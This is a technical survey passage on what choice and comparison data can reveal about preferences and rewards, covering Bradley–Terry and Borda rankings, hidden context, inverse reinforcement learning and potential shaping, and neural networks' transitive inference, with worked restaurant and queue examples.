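With two frequencies of 67%, the lower limit is 33%, which the first population reaches. The limit guarantees a majority for A only if the two frequencies add to more than 150%. In the earlier chain, with frequencies of 75% and 60%, the Bradley–Terry prediction was 82%. If those choices came from many consistent people instead of one erratic person, the figure could be as low as 35%. Similarly, if 75% of diners prefer the soup to the salad and 60% prefer the soup to the curry, anywhere from 15% to 100% of them could prefer the curry to the salad.

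The lower limit falls as a chain gets longer, because different people can disagree at each step. In a chain of five states, if 90% of people prefer each state to the next, at least 60% prefer the first to the last.

*Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2026) uses this inequality to test consistency. With up to five states, a set of choice frequencies fits some population of consistent rankings exactly when every three states satisfy the inequality in every order. For example, frequencies of 90% for A over B, 90% for B over C and 60% for A over C fail the test, although they satisfy weak stochastic transitivity. The population with the majority cycle passes the test but violates weak stochastic transitivity, so neither condition implies the other.

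Larger sets need many more inequalities. *Primary Facets of Order Polytopes* (Doignon and Rexhep, 2015) gives the minimum number as 40 for five states, 910 for six, 87,472 for seven and at least 488 million for eight. It also notes a 1960 result that if one person's utilities vary at random from one choice to the next, the frequencies of their choices match those of some mixture of fixed rankings. Repeated choices by one person can therefore be as ambiguous as choices by a crowd, unless the learner also assumes something about how the utilities vary.

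### Borda count

A learner that fits one set of utilities to people with different preferences still gets a ranking. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, call the result the utility function of a "mythical user". Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out which ranking the learner gets. Hidden context is their term for anything that affects people's choices but isn't an input to the learner's model, such as who is choosing or what standard they apply.

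If every pair of states appears equally often, the Bradley–Terry model provably ranks states by their Borda count. A state's Borda count is how often people choose it over another state, averaged over all the other states. The name comes from a voting rule that gives candidates points for their position on each ballot.

At the most probable utilities, the model's expected number of wins for each state equals the actual number. If all states face the same opponents equally often, a state with a higher utility has more expected wins, so ranking the states by utility gives the same order as ranking them by actual wins.

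Suppose a restaurant serves two vegetarian dishes, A and B, and two meat dishes, C and D. Everyone prefers A to B and C to D. 60% of customers prefer both vegetarian dishes to both meat dishes, so they rank the dishes ABCD. The other 40% prefer both meat dishes, so they rank them CDAB. If all six pairs appear equally often, A wins 73% of its comparisons, C wins 60%, B wins 40% and D wins 27%. The fitted model therefore ranks C above B, although 60% of customers prefer B to C.

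The ranking also depends on which pairs the learner observes. Suppose it never sees A compared with C, but sees each compared with B and D in the same proportions.

| Comparisons with D | Comparisons with B | A wins | C wins | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 75% | 90% | 55% | A |
| 60% | 40% | 76% | 76% | Tie |
| 75% | 25% | 70% | 85% | C |

Everyone prefers A to B and C to D, so comparisons with B favour A and comparisons with D favour C. Although 60% of customers prefer A to C throughout, the learner's answer depends on how often each of the other dishes was on offer. Unlimited data would remove the uncertainty in that answer, but the answer would still depend on the sampling. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that people who understand this could influence the outcome through the comparisons they supply. For example, a customer who wanted more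 meat dishes on the menu could submit many comparisons between C and D.

### Majorities and average utility

With several choosers, we can define the correct ranking of A and C by which one most people would choose or by which one gives people more utility on average. Comparisons don't always determine which has the higher average utility.

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on university admissions. It asks its mostly well-off users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users each lose one unit of utility from seeing it and the other 20% each gain ten, so showing it raises average utility by 1.2. If the 20% gained only two units each, showing it would lower the average by 0.4. In both cases, 80% of users choose not to see it, so the comparisons are identical. The researchers prove that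 no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from such comparisons, even with unlimited data on every pair.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Bradley–Terry model does recover the ranking by average utility if the hidden context shifts every state's utility independently and with the same, reasonably well-behaved distribution. Random errors of judgement might meet this condition, but the customers' tastes in the restaurant example don't, because someone who likes one meat dish more than average also likes the other more.

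Gölz and colleagues study populations in which each person chooses erratically, following their own Bradley–Terry model. People's errors then give some information about the strength of their preferences, but not enough to guarantee the best average utility. Suppose utilities range from 0 to 1, and someone choosing between an option worth 0 and an option worth 1 picks the better one 99.3% of the time. If each person answers only one question, then for any method there are populations where it achieves only about 39% of the best possible average utility. This is a worst case, and most populations may be much easier.

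A learner can at least look for signs of hidden context. Siththaranjan and colleagues developed a method that estimates both the average and the spread of each state's utility. They trained it on the same helpfulness and harmlessness judgements that Kobalczyk and van der Schaar later used. In one version of the method, the states' average utilities explained 89% of the variation in utility for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined. This suggests that the combined data mixed conflicting standards.

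They also tested whether the models would score a harmful answer above a safe one on questions designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary model trained on the combined data did so in 25% of cases. Penalizing states with a wide spread of utilities reduced this to 13–20%, depending on the version, and lowered the model's accuracy at judging helpfulness by at most two percentage points.

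### Choosing the best of three

The utilities of different states can be correlated, which the spread of each state's utility doesn't show. People who like one tuna dish probably like another, so we can learn about the second from a choice about the first. Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, prove that comparisons between two states can't determine these correlations. They assume that utilities across the population follow a joint bell curve. With three or more states, infinitely many combinations of averages and correlations then produce the same set of pairwise choice frequencies.

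In the simplest case, all the averages are equal, and people choose each state over any other 50% of the time, whatever the correlations. Suppose A and B are almost identical tuna dishes and C is an egg dish. If the utilities have equal spreads and we offer all three dishes at once, the people who prefer tuna split between A and B, so C gets 50% of the choices and the tuna dishes get 25% each. If all three utilities were independent, each dish would get a third. Best-of-three choices therefore distinguish two populations that look the same in every pairwise comparison. They would also distinguish the three populations of consistent choosers above, which differ in their first choices.

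Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that adding best-of-three choices to the pairwise ones is enough to identify all the averages and correlations, apart from changes of scale and shifts that affect every state equally. The learner doesn't need to offer every group of three, but each pair of states has to appear together in enough choices. If A and C never appear together, the correlation between them remains unknown.

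The method can still rank A and C in that case. Suppose the learner observes choices among A, B and D, and among B, C and D, both from pairs and from all three. The choices within each group determine the differences in average utility between its states, up to an unknown scale. B and D belong to both groups, so the learner can use the variation in the difference between their utilities to put both sets of estimates on the same scale. It can then compare the averages of A and C. Under the bell-curve assumption, most people prefer the state with the higher average, so the comparison also shows which state the majority prefers, but not the size of the majority.

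In simulations with equal averages and strong correlations, each model predicted a person's choice between two states from that person's ranking of four others. A model trained on pairwise choices was right 50% of the time, no better than guessing, while one trained on best-of-three choices was right 79%.

The gains were smaller on real preferences. For a set of sushi that everyone had ranked in full, accuracy was 68% with best-of-three choices, 65% with pairwise choices and 66% with a model that ignored correlations. For films, the best-of-three model was more accurate than the pairwise model but about as accurate as the one that ignored correlations, because differences in average popularity explained most of the choices.

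Correlations mattered more for choosing a menu. The model without them picked two kinds of tuna for a two-item sushi menu. The best-of-three model replaced one with sea urchin, which many people dislike but which appeals to people less keen on tuna. More people then found their favourite on the menu.

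## Actions whose consequences come later

So far, each choice has ended with the state it led to. Usually other states follow, and an agent that looks ahead takes them into account when it chooses. Someone who joins a long queue probably doesn't enjoy queueing, but wants what is at the end of it.

We therefore need to separate two kinds of utility. A state's reward is what the agent gets from the state itself. The state's value also includes the rewards the agent can reach from it later, each multiplied by a discount factor for every step of delay. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 10 one step away is worth 9 now. Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring rewards from the actions of an agent that tries to maximise value.

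### A queue and a snack bar

Suppose the left road now leads to state A, a queue outside a restaurant. The queue has a reward of 0, but it leads to dinner, which has a reward of 10. The right road leads to state B, a snack bar with a reward of 5, after which the evening ends. With a discount factor of 0.9, A has a value of 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 and B has a value of 5, so the agent turns left.

The learner can correctly infer that A has the higher value, but this doesn't show which state is better in itself. The snack bar is better, by 5. If the kitchen closes and the queue leads to nothing, A's value falls to 0 and the agent turns right. A learner that had inferred that the agent likes A itself would predict another left turn.

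The earlier results about unseen pairs still apply to values. If the agent also chooses B over C, it should choose A over C, provided what follows each state hasn't changed. If the kitchen closes, the chain no longer supports this prediction. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) connects this problem to Robert Lucas's 1976 critique of economic models. Lucas argued that people's decision rules change when policy does, so a model of their current behaviour can't predict the effects of a new policy.

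### Potential shaping

The agent's left turn fits both of these reward functions:

| Reward function | Queue | Dinner | Snack bar | Value of left | Value of right | Value of left if the kitchen closes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r | 0 | 10 | 5 | 9 | 5 | 0 |
| r′ | 9 | 0 | 5 | 9 | 5 | 9 |

Under r′, the agent loves queueing and gets nothing from dinner. The two functions are related by potential shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced in 1999. To shape a reward function, we pick any number Φ(s) for each state, with 0 for states where everything ends, and change the reward for moving from s to s′ to

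R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount. Here Φ is 10 for the queue and 0 elsewhere. Entering the queue gains 0.9 × 10 = 9, and leaving it loses 10 one step later, which is also worth 9. Along any route, the added terms cancel except for −Φ at the starting state. Since this is the same for every route from that state, the agent's choices don't change.

Shaping changes the reward for every way of leaving the queue, including going home hungry. If the learner also subtracted 10 for going home, turning left with the kitchen closed would be worth 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0, and the learner would correctly predict that the agent turns right. But the agent has never gone home from the queue, so the learner has no reason, based on the agent's choices, to subtract anything. A learner that assumes going home has no effect, as in the table, predicts the wrong turn.

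### What noisy choices leave open

A perfectly reliable agent's choice shows only which road has the higher value. Cao and colleagues study a noisy agent, for which the log-odds of choosing one action over another equal the difference in their values divided by a noise level λ. If λ is 1 and the left and right roads have values of 9 and 5, the agent turns left with log-odds of 9 − 5 = 4, or 98% of the time.

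They prove that even exact frequencies leave the reward open up to an arbitrary value function. If π(a|s) is how often the agent takes action a in state s, and T(s′|s, a) is the probability that this leads to s′, the learner can choose any function v and calculate

f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′).

An agent with the reward f would behave exactly as observed, and v would be its value function. In this notation, rewards belong to actions, so the queue's own reward counts as the reward for turning left, and v(queue) is the value of what comes next. The 98% fits both a v(queue) of 10, which would make the queue 5 worse than the snack bar, and a v(queue) of 0, which would make it 4 better.

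An environment with 100 states and four actions in each has 400 unknown rewards. The action frequencies in each state add up to 1, so they provide only 300 independent numbers, which leaves one unknown for each state.

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) also credits this result to 2002 economics work by Magnac and Thesmar. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends it to continuous states and actions, where the data also don't determine rewards in places the agent never visits. A learner can still use an added rule to choose one of the possible rewards. But *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) shows that shaping doesn't affect how well a reward fits the data, so the choice depends on the rule, as it did with penalties on feature weights.

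### A second environment

Suppose the learner also observes a less patient agent, with the same rewards but a discount of 0.5. Under r, both roads are worth 5 to this agent, so it turns left half the time. Under r′, it still turns left 98% of the time. If the learner observes 50%, it has two equations:

- queue + 0.9 × dinner − snack = 4;
- queue + 0.5 × dinner − snack = 0.

Dinner therefore has a reward of 10, and the queue's reward is 5 below the snack bar's. The learner can now rank the queue and the snack bar by their own rewards, even though neither agent chose the snack bar more than half the time. This assumes that nothing of value follows dinner or the snack. The learner could find out the same thing from the original agent if the restaurant ran out of food four times in nine, because that would also reduce the value of turning left to 5.

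Cao and colleagues prove that two environments or discounts are generally enough to fix the reward up to a constant if they are "value-distinguishing". Suppose that two functions of the state, w and w̃, satisfy

w(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) w(s′) = w̃(s) − γ̃ Σ T̃(s′|s, a) w̃(s′)

for every state and action, where the tildes mark the second environment. The environments are value-distinguishing if at least one of these functions must then be constant. In other words, no change in the reward other than a constant could be explained as a change in value in both environments. If no reward fits both agents, they don't share one.

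Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this condition into a test of a matrix's rank. The condition held in all 100 of their trials on randomly generated environments with 18 states and five actions. They also show that it must fail if part of the state, such as the weather, changes independently of everything else. No number of agents is then enough to identify the reward. An agent may love sunny days, but its choices don't reveal this because it can't affect the weather.

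That kind of ambiguity needn't prevent accurate predictions. Rolland and colleagues prove that observations from two environments are enough to predict behaviour in a third if and only if observing an agent in the third would not narrow down the reward any further. In their experiment with a windy grid, observing agents under four wind patterns was enough to predict the best actions under any other pattern, although the reward was still not identifiable.

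### Features and the rank test

Shared features can make a reward identifiable when the environments alone do not. In Theorem 7, Rolland and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features, and put the unknown values and weights into one matrix:

| Rows | Values in environment 1 | Values in environment 2 | Feature weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| For each action a in turn | I − γ₁T¹ₐ | I − γ₂T²ₐ | 0 |
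| For each action a again | I − γ₁T¹ₐ | 0 | fₐ |

I is the identity matrix, γ₁ and γ₂ are the discounts, T¹ₐ and T²ₐ contain the probabilities of moving between states under action a, and fₐ contains each state's features for that action. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if

rank = 2|S| + d − 1,

where |S| is the number of states. This version applies when some choice of weights gives every state and action the same reward. If no choice does, a rank of 2|S| + d is enough to recover the reward exactly.

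The theorem requires known transition probabilities, linearly independent features (no feature is a weighted sum of the others), and two noisily optimal agents with the same reward. If the learner only has estimates of the transition probabilities, small errors can change the rank, so the simple test may be misleading. For the version without features, Rolland and colleagues give a safety margin that grows with the size of the errors.

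One application of the theorem is to a 400-state model of a firm that invests while its productivity varies randomly, outside the firm's control. Without features, the matrix had a rank of 552 instead of the required 799. With three features (sales, existing capital and new investment), the larger matrix had a rank of 803, which is 2 × 400 + 3, so the reward was exactly identifiable.

This test, like the earlier span condition, takes the features as given. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, warns that if the model omits part of the state, the learned reward can absorb people's beliefs or the constraints they face. A commuter who avoids a road because of a locked gate may then appear to dislike the road.

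### A learner that chooses the environment

In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) consider a learner that can decide where each action leads. The learner can let the agent choose between staying in the queue forever and staying in the snack bar forever, which removes the later consequences that made the queue attractive. The agent now chooses the snack bar, which is the better state in itself.

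Their method has two stages:

1. Find the best and worst states through direct choices of this kind. The learner can test many separate pairs in one environment and keep only the winners for the next round, so it can find the best of 1,000 states in about ten rounds.
2. For every other state, offer a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states. Adjust the probabilities until the agent is nearly indifferent.

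In our example, the agent would be indifferent between the snack bar and a fifty-fifty gamble between dinner and the queue, so the snack bar's reward is halfway between theirs. Each answer halves the range of possible positions, so ten answers locate a state to within about a thousandth of the whole range. The number of environments needed for d states and an error of ε grows only with log(d/ε). The learner can then rank every pair of states, but it can't determine the zero point of the rewards, because adding the same constant to all of them changes none of the agent's choices here. It can't determine their scale either, because Amin and Singh assume a perfectly reliable agent, which would make the same choices if all its rewards were doubled.

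Few learners have this much control, so Amin and Singh also consider one that can only add walls to a maze. Suppose the agent goes to square y, four steps away, instead of square x, eleven steps away, and stays there. With a discount of 0.9 and no rewards elsewhere, y's reward must be at least 0.9⁷, or 48%, of x's. Different walls change the distances and therefore this minimum. In simulated mazes with one square worth 10 and five worth 1, even the best estimate from a single maze was off by more than 5 on its worst square. Amin and Singh prove that always choosing the most informative next maze needs at most a logarithmic factor more mazes than the best possible strategy.

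Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, tested a similar idea with rewards based on features. A teacher who knew the true reward chose which of several dozen grid layouts to use and what to show the learner in each. In ten layouts the teacher hadn't used, the learner then behaved optimally in one type of grid and almost optimally in another. The same number of examples spread at random across the layouts gave worse results. In a grid with lava, for instance, most randomly chosen pairs of routes touched the lava equally often, so comparing them revealed little about how bad the lava was.

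A learner can also change the environment by taking part in it. In *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026), the learner is a player whose actions determine the environment the observed agent faces.

### Demonstrations and comparisons of trajectories

The learner can watch an agent act or ask someone to compare trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions. Skalse and colleagues worked out what each kind of data leaves undetermined about the reward, assuming unlimited data and people who judge a trajectory by its summed, discounted reward.

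| Data | Changes in the reward that the data can't rule out |
|---|---|
| Actions of a perfectly optimal agent | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal in each state the agent reaches |
| Actions of a noisy agent | Potential shaping, changes that keep each action's average reward the same, and changes in places the agent can't reach |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Potential shaping with the same Φ in every starting state, and changes in places the agent can't reach |
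| Noisy comparisons of trajectory fragments | Changes to the rewards of impossible steps |

Comparisons of whole trajectories leave less ambiguity about the reward than demonstrations do, because they can involve different starting states. Shaping adds −Φ to a trajectory's total, where Φ belongs to the starting state, so comparing trajectories from two starting states reveals any difference in Φ between them. But both of our agent's routes start at the junction. The whole evenings total 9 and 5 under both r and r′, so comparing them still doesn't let the learner rank the queue against the snack bar. Comparing only the first steps would settle that ranking, because their rewards are 0 and 5 under r but 9 and 5 under r′.

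An average reward also does not determine the reward of each outcome. Suppose a road leads to a café half the time and a bakery half the time, and the average reward is 5. The café could be worth 10 and the bakery 0, or the reverse. If the road later always leads to the café, taking it would be worth 10 in the first case and 0 in the second, which could lead to very different behaviour. Skalse and colleagues prove that when an action's transition probabilities change, this ambiguity can leave its expected reward completely undetermined.

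Demonstrations can still be more useful when data are scarce. Larian and colleagues found that five demonstrations ruled out more rewards than five comparisons did. Demonstrating an optimal route shows that it is at least as good as every other route from the same starting point, while a comparison ranks it against only one alternative. With unlimited data, however, comparisons ruled out more rewards.

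Noise is important here, as it was for utilities. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, describe a choice between a safe action worth 0 and a risky one that is equally likely to lead to a win or to a loss of 10. Someone who reliably prefers the larger reward ranks the win above the safe outcome and the safe outcome above the loss, whether the win is worth 11 or 9. But the risky action is better on average if the win is worth 11, and worse if it is worth 9.

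### How people judge part of a trajectory

The advantage of comparing fragments depends on people judging them by summed reward alone. Someone comparing a clip of a person joining the queue with one of a person entering the snack bar may prefer the first because they expect dinner to follow. Knox and colleagues propose that people instead judge a fragment by its regret, which is how much value its actions lose compared with the best available ones. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) proposes the bootstrapped return, which is the fragment's summed reward plus the value the person expects afterward.

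| Basis of judgement | Joining the queue | Entering the snack bar | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed reward | 0 | 5 | Snack bar |
| Regret (lower is better) | 0 | 4 | Queue |
| Bootstrapped return, expecting dinner | 9 | 5 | Queue |
| Bootstrapped return, believing the kitchen is closed | 0 | 5 | Snack bar |

If people judge by bootstrapped return and the learner assumes summed reward, it will mistake the value of dinner for a liking for queues.

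Knox and colleagues tested two of these models on 1,812 preferences from 50 people, who compared short clips of a delivery van moving around a grid. The summed-reward model had a prediction error of 0.62 and the regret model 0.57, compared with 0.69 for guessing. Given enough comparisons, both models led to near-optimal driving, but the regret model did so more often with small datasets. The researchers had collected some of the data to help the summed-reward model, which without that data did worse than choosing actions at random.

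These results favour taking the future into account, but they don't show whether people judge decisions or expected outcomes, because no action's result in the delivery task depended on chance. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) note in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* that regret and the change in expected return give the same preferences in such tasks. They differ when chance affects the result, because someone can make a good decision and get a bad outcome.

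The summed-reward model has another problem when tasks can end at different times. If all segments have the same length, adding a constant to every reward doesn't change any comparison, but it may change the best behaviour. Knox and colleagues give the example of an agent that loses 1 for every step until it reaches a goal. Adding 2 to every reward turns each step into a gain of 1, and the agent now does best by never reaching the goal. Adding a constant is harmless in Cao and colleagues' setting because their agent never stops acting.

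Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret always identify the optimal actions, even if the comparisons contain no noise. But this guarantee covers only the environment in which people made the comparisons. Potential shaping changes the value of every action in a state by the same amount, so it doesn't affect regret. In the table, the regrets are 0 and 4 under both r and r′, so the learner can infer that turning left is best tonight, but not what the agent would do if the kitchen closed.

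Regret also requires people to have correct beliefs. In an example from Marklund and Van Roy, someone wants a robot to reach a treasure on the right of a grid. They wrongly believe that if the robot leaves on the left, it will reappear on the right, so they prefer to see it move left. A learner that knows the grid has walls, and assumes the person knows this too, will infer a large reward on the left.

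The bootstrapped-return model avoids this error by estimating the reward and the person's expectations separately. Marklund and Van Roy simulated two people who wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a five-by-five grid, one of whom believed the robot could pass through the outer walls. The learner recovered the same reward from both people, but it needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to a tenth of the range of rewards. It learned faster when both segments in a pair ended in the same state, because the expected future was the same for both segments and cancelled out. In our example, the person could compare two evenings that both end at home, one spent queueing without dinner and the other at the snack bar.

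The bootstrapped-return model still works if people judge by summed reward, since it can set all the expected future values to zero. A summed-reward model can't do the same for people who judge by bootstrapped return. However, Marklund and Van Roy tested the bootstrapped-return model on simulated choices that followed its own assumptions, so their experiment doesn't show that it describes real people.

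Recent methods make different assumptions. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) simulates human judgements using regret, because Knox and colleagues found that regret predicts real judgements better. *SP3O* (2026) uses a model between summed reward and regret, on the grounds that people who watch a segment can partly foresee what will happen next.

Another approach is to get people to judge segments the way the learner assumes they do. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that people closely followed either summed reward or regret when they were shown the relevant totals or trained to use that rule. Displaying the totals requires already knowing the reward, so of the two, only training is practical. In a follow-up experiment, people trained on one task didn't apply one of the rules to a new task, possibly because of fatigue. Changing only the wording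 of the question also helped, but the effect was statistically significant only for some rules and settings.

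## How neural networks rank pairs they were not trained on

From an agent's six choices between neighbours in a chain of seven states, a learner can infer the agent's preferences for the other 15 pairs, but only if it assumes that the agent has a ranking. A neural network can fit the six choices without that assumption. It could memorize them, give arbitrary answers for the other pairs and still get a perfect score in training.

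Psychologists use almost the same set-up to study reasoning in people and animals. In a transitive inference task, a subject learns to choose A over B, B over C and so on down to F over G, with feedback after each choice. It must then choose between items it has never seen together, such as B and D. Primates, birds, rodents and insects can all do this, according to *Emergent neural dynamics and geometry for generalization in a transitive inference task* (Kay, Biderman and colleagues, 2024). The items are usually arbitrary images, so their appearance gives no clue to their order.

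A subject can answer an unseen pair correctly without having inferred a ranking. A always wins in training and G always loses, so the subject could learn only to pick A and avoid G. That rule gets nine of the 15 unseen pairs right, and guessing on the other six would bring the subject's accuracy to 80%. The six pairs that include neither A nor G are therefore the most informative.

### Ranks and lookup tables

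*A mathematical theory of relational generalization in transitive inference* (Lippl, Kay and colleagues, 2024) shows which networks make these inferences. At one extreme, a network represents the two items separately and adds up a contribution from each. In effect, it learns a rank for every item and subtracts the second item's rank from the first's, choosing the first item if the result is positive. Ranks that reproduce the six trained choices must decrease from A to G, so the network also gets all 15 unseen pairs right. This is the earlier utility model with an indicator feature for each state. Ferrera, Lippl and colleagues (2026) fit that model to the task by least squares in *Transitive reasoning as linear classification*. Reward models also score each response separately and subtract one score from the other.

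At the other extreme, a network represents only the pair as a whole. It is a lookup table, with separate entries for A–B and B–C and nothing that connects them. It can learn any set of answers, including contradictory ones, but its entry for A–C stays at zero because no training example changes it.

Most networks fall somewhere between the two, because their hidden units respond partly to each item and partly to the combination. Lippl and colleagues found that a single number, the conjunctivity factor α, determines how a network with a fixed hidden layer behaves on this task. Cheng and Lippl (2026), in *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization*, define it as

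α = 1 − 2(κₒ − κ_d) / (κₛ − κ_d).

Each κ measures how similar the hidden layer's responses to two inputs are. κₛ applies when the inputs are the same pair, κₒ when they share one item in the same position (A–B and A–C), and κ_d when they share neither item. If the network represents the two items in a pair separately, κₒ is exactly halfway between κ_d and κₛ, and α is 0. If sharing one item makes the responses no more similar than sharing none, α is 1.

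For networks with one hidden layer, α is typically between 0 and 0.3. It is about 0.15 for a ReLU network, a common type whose hidden units output zero unless their input is positive. If κₛ = 1 and κ_d = 0, this means κₒ = 0.425, so a ReLU network is much closer to a set of ranks than to a lookup table.

### The smallest case

Suppose a network trains on A over B and B over C, with a target output of 1 for each. Its hidden layer is fixed and only the output weights change. Cheng and Lippl show that the output for any such network has the form

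output for A–B = r(A) − r(B) + t(A, B),

where r is the rank of an item and t is a correction that applies to that pair alone. The two training examples then require

- r(A) − r(B) + t(A, B) = 1;
- r(B) − r(C) + t(B, C) = 1.

Ranks of 1, 0 and −1 with no corrections satisfy both equations, but so do ranks of 0 with corrections of 1. The corrections work like the free terms in the feature model, so the training data don't determine the output for A–C.

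The training procedure does. If the output weights start at zero and the network adjusts them by gradient descent (repeated small steps that reduce the error), they end up at the solution with the smallest sum of squares, known as the minimum-norm solution. In terms of ranks and corrections, that sum is proportional to

2/(1 − α) × [r(A)² + r(B)² + r(C)²] + 1/α × [t(A, B)² + t(B, C)²].

When α is small, corrections are expensive and ranks are cheap. The two training examples mirror each other, so the cheapest solution has ranks of r, 0 and −r and a correction of 1 − r for both pairs. The cost becomes

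4r²/(1 − α) + 2(1 − r)²/α.

Setting its derivative to zero gives 2αr = (1 − α)(1 − r), and hence r = (1 − α)/(1 + α). No training example involves A–C, so its correction stays at zero and the output is

r(A) − r(C) = 2(1 − α)/(1 + α).

This is the network's margin for A over C, meaning how far its output falls on the correct side of zero.

| α | r(A) | Correction for each trained pair | Margin for A over C |
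|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.26 | 1.48 |
| 1/3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The margin is positive for every α below 1, so the network ranks A over C even if it relies heavily on corrections. When α is below 1/3, the margin for the unseen pair exceeds the trained pairs' margin of 1, so random disturbances are less likely to reverse its ranking.

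The network correctly predicts A over C because, as in earlier cases, the result depends on a penalty, and keeping the weights small happens to produce a ranking. If the agent's real preferences formed a cycle, with C over A, the network would still predict A over C from these two examples, with the same margin.

Cheng and Lippl also give a formula for longer chains. With seven items and α at 0.15, the ranks are 1.20, 0.62, 0.26, 0, −0.26, −0.62 and −1.20, which gives these margins:

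| Places apart in the order | Average margin |
|---|---|
| 1 (trained) | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 1.04 |
| 4 | 1.39 |
| 5 | 1.82 |
| 6 | 2.40 |

Among the unseen pairs, the margin is larger when the two items are farther apart in the order. Psychologists call this pattern the symbolic distance effect when it occurs in people and animals. Margins are also larger for pairs near the ends of the order, with 0.93 for A over C and 0.53 for C over E. Lippl and colleagues found that a broad range of simple learning models reproduce the patterns seen in people and animals, although nobody designed the models to do so.

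### One exception to the order

Real choices may not fit a ranking perfectly. Cheng and Lippl tested this by training networks on nine items, A to I, using all the neighbouring pairs in order plus one pair that broke the order, F over D. The choices D over E, E over F and F over D form a cycle.

The cycle needn't affect the rest of the order. There is still a directed path from C to G and none from G to C. If we treat D, E and F as tied, everything above them should still beat everything below them. Cheng and Lippl checked this assumption against Texas Hold'em poker, where the odds of one starting hand beating another form real cycles. In most of the cases they sampled, hands above a cycle beat hands below it.

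Solving for the minimum-norm ranks shows what the exception does:

| Item | Rank at α = 0 | Rank at α = 0.15 | Rank at α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1.15 | 0.36 |
| B | 2 | 0.55 | 0.09 |
| C | 1 | 0.15 | −0.02 |
| D | 0 | −0.19 | −0.17 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| F | 0 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| G | −1 | −0.15 | 0.02 |
| H | −2 | −0.55 | −0.09 |
| I | −3 | −1.15 | −0.36 |

A network with α = 0 ties D, E and F and ranks everything else correctly, but it can't reproduce the three choices in the cycle. With α above 0 and no regularization (no penalty on large weights during training), the network reproduces all its training choices, using corrections for the ones its ranks get wrong. But the exception weakens its other inferences. At α = 0.15, the margin for C over G is 0.30, compared with 0.70 without the exception in the training data. Once α passes 1/3, the network ranks G above C.

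This happens because large ranks are penalized. The network can reduce the penalty by shifting A, B and C together towards zero, and G, H and I likewise. The two groups then move closer together, and the ranks have to rise from D to F instead of staying level. Larger corrections inside the cycle compensate for this rise, and they are penalized only lightly when α is high.

Pairs with one item inside the cycle fail at a lower α. At α = 0.15, the network puts F slightly above C, even though a directed path leads from C to F. Cheng and Lippl leave such pairs out of their 2026 test. In a shorter 2025 study, *A Mathematical Theory of Relational Generalization in the Face of Exceptions*, they used seven items with the exception E over C and found that the network needed an α below about 0.3. The first pair to fail there is B and E, which also has one item inside the cycle. With nine items, the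 equivalent limit is about 0.13. This fits their finding that adding items outside the cycle makes the task much harder, while lengthening the cycle matters less.

Regularization makes the problem worse. Let ρ be the strength of the penalty divided by κₛ − κ_d. In the nine-item example, the network reverses C and G once 3α + 2ρ is greater than 1. For a ReLU network, this happens when ρ is above 0.275. The penalty also weakens the corrections, so as it grows, the network still gets F over D right but eventually gets D over E and E over F wrong. Regularization often helps a network with new examples of the kind it trained on, so someone who tuned the penalty on familiar pairs could worsen the network's rankings of unseen pairs without noticing.

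Cheng and Lippl then fine-tuned four language models with one to four billion parameters on questions about which of two sports teams or poker hands would win. When the training pairs contained no exception to the ranking, the models generally ranked unseen pairs better than chance. When an exception created a cycle, they still did so for pairs within the group above the cycle and within the group below it. For pairs with one member from each group, accuracy varied widely, and some models fell below 50%, which means they were making systematic errors instead of guessing.

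The details also matched the theory. When the researchers trained only a model's final layer, stronger regularization eventually pushed accuracy on C and G below chance, and accuracy fell more on D over E and E over F than on F over D. The theory did less well with low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added weights, because the number of added weights didn't affect the results the way regularization did. The theory also treats all items as interchangeable, so it can't explain why most of the models learned a true ranking of poker hands better than the same ranking reversed.

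### Networks that learn their own features

The networks described so far keep their hidden layer fixed, but networks usually train all their layers, which lets them learn features suited to the task. Lippl and colleagues found that networks that learned their features generalized poorly on transitive inference and made unusual errors, although feature learning improves generalization on many other tasks. Training still leads to small weights, but this now includes the hidden weights, and the solution that keeps them all small encodes the items locally, without the overall ranking that transitivity requires.

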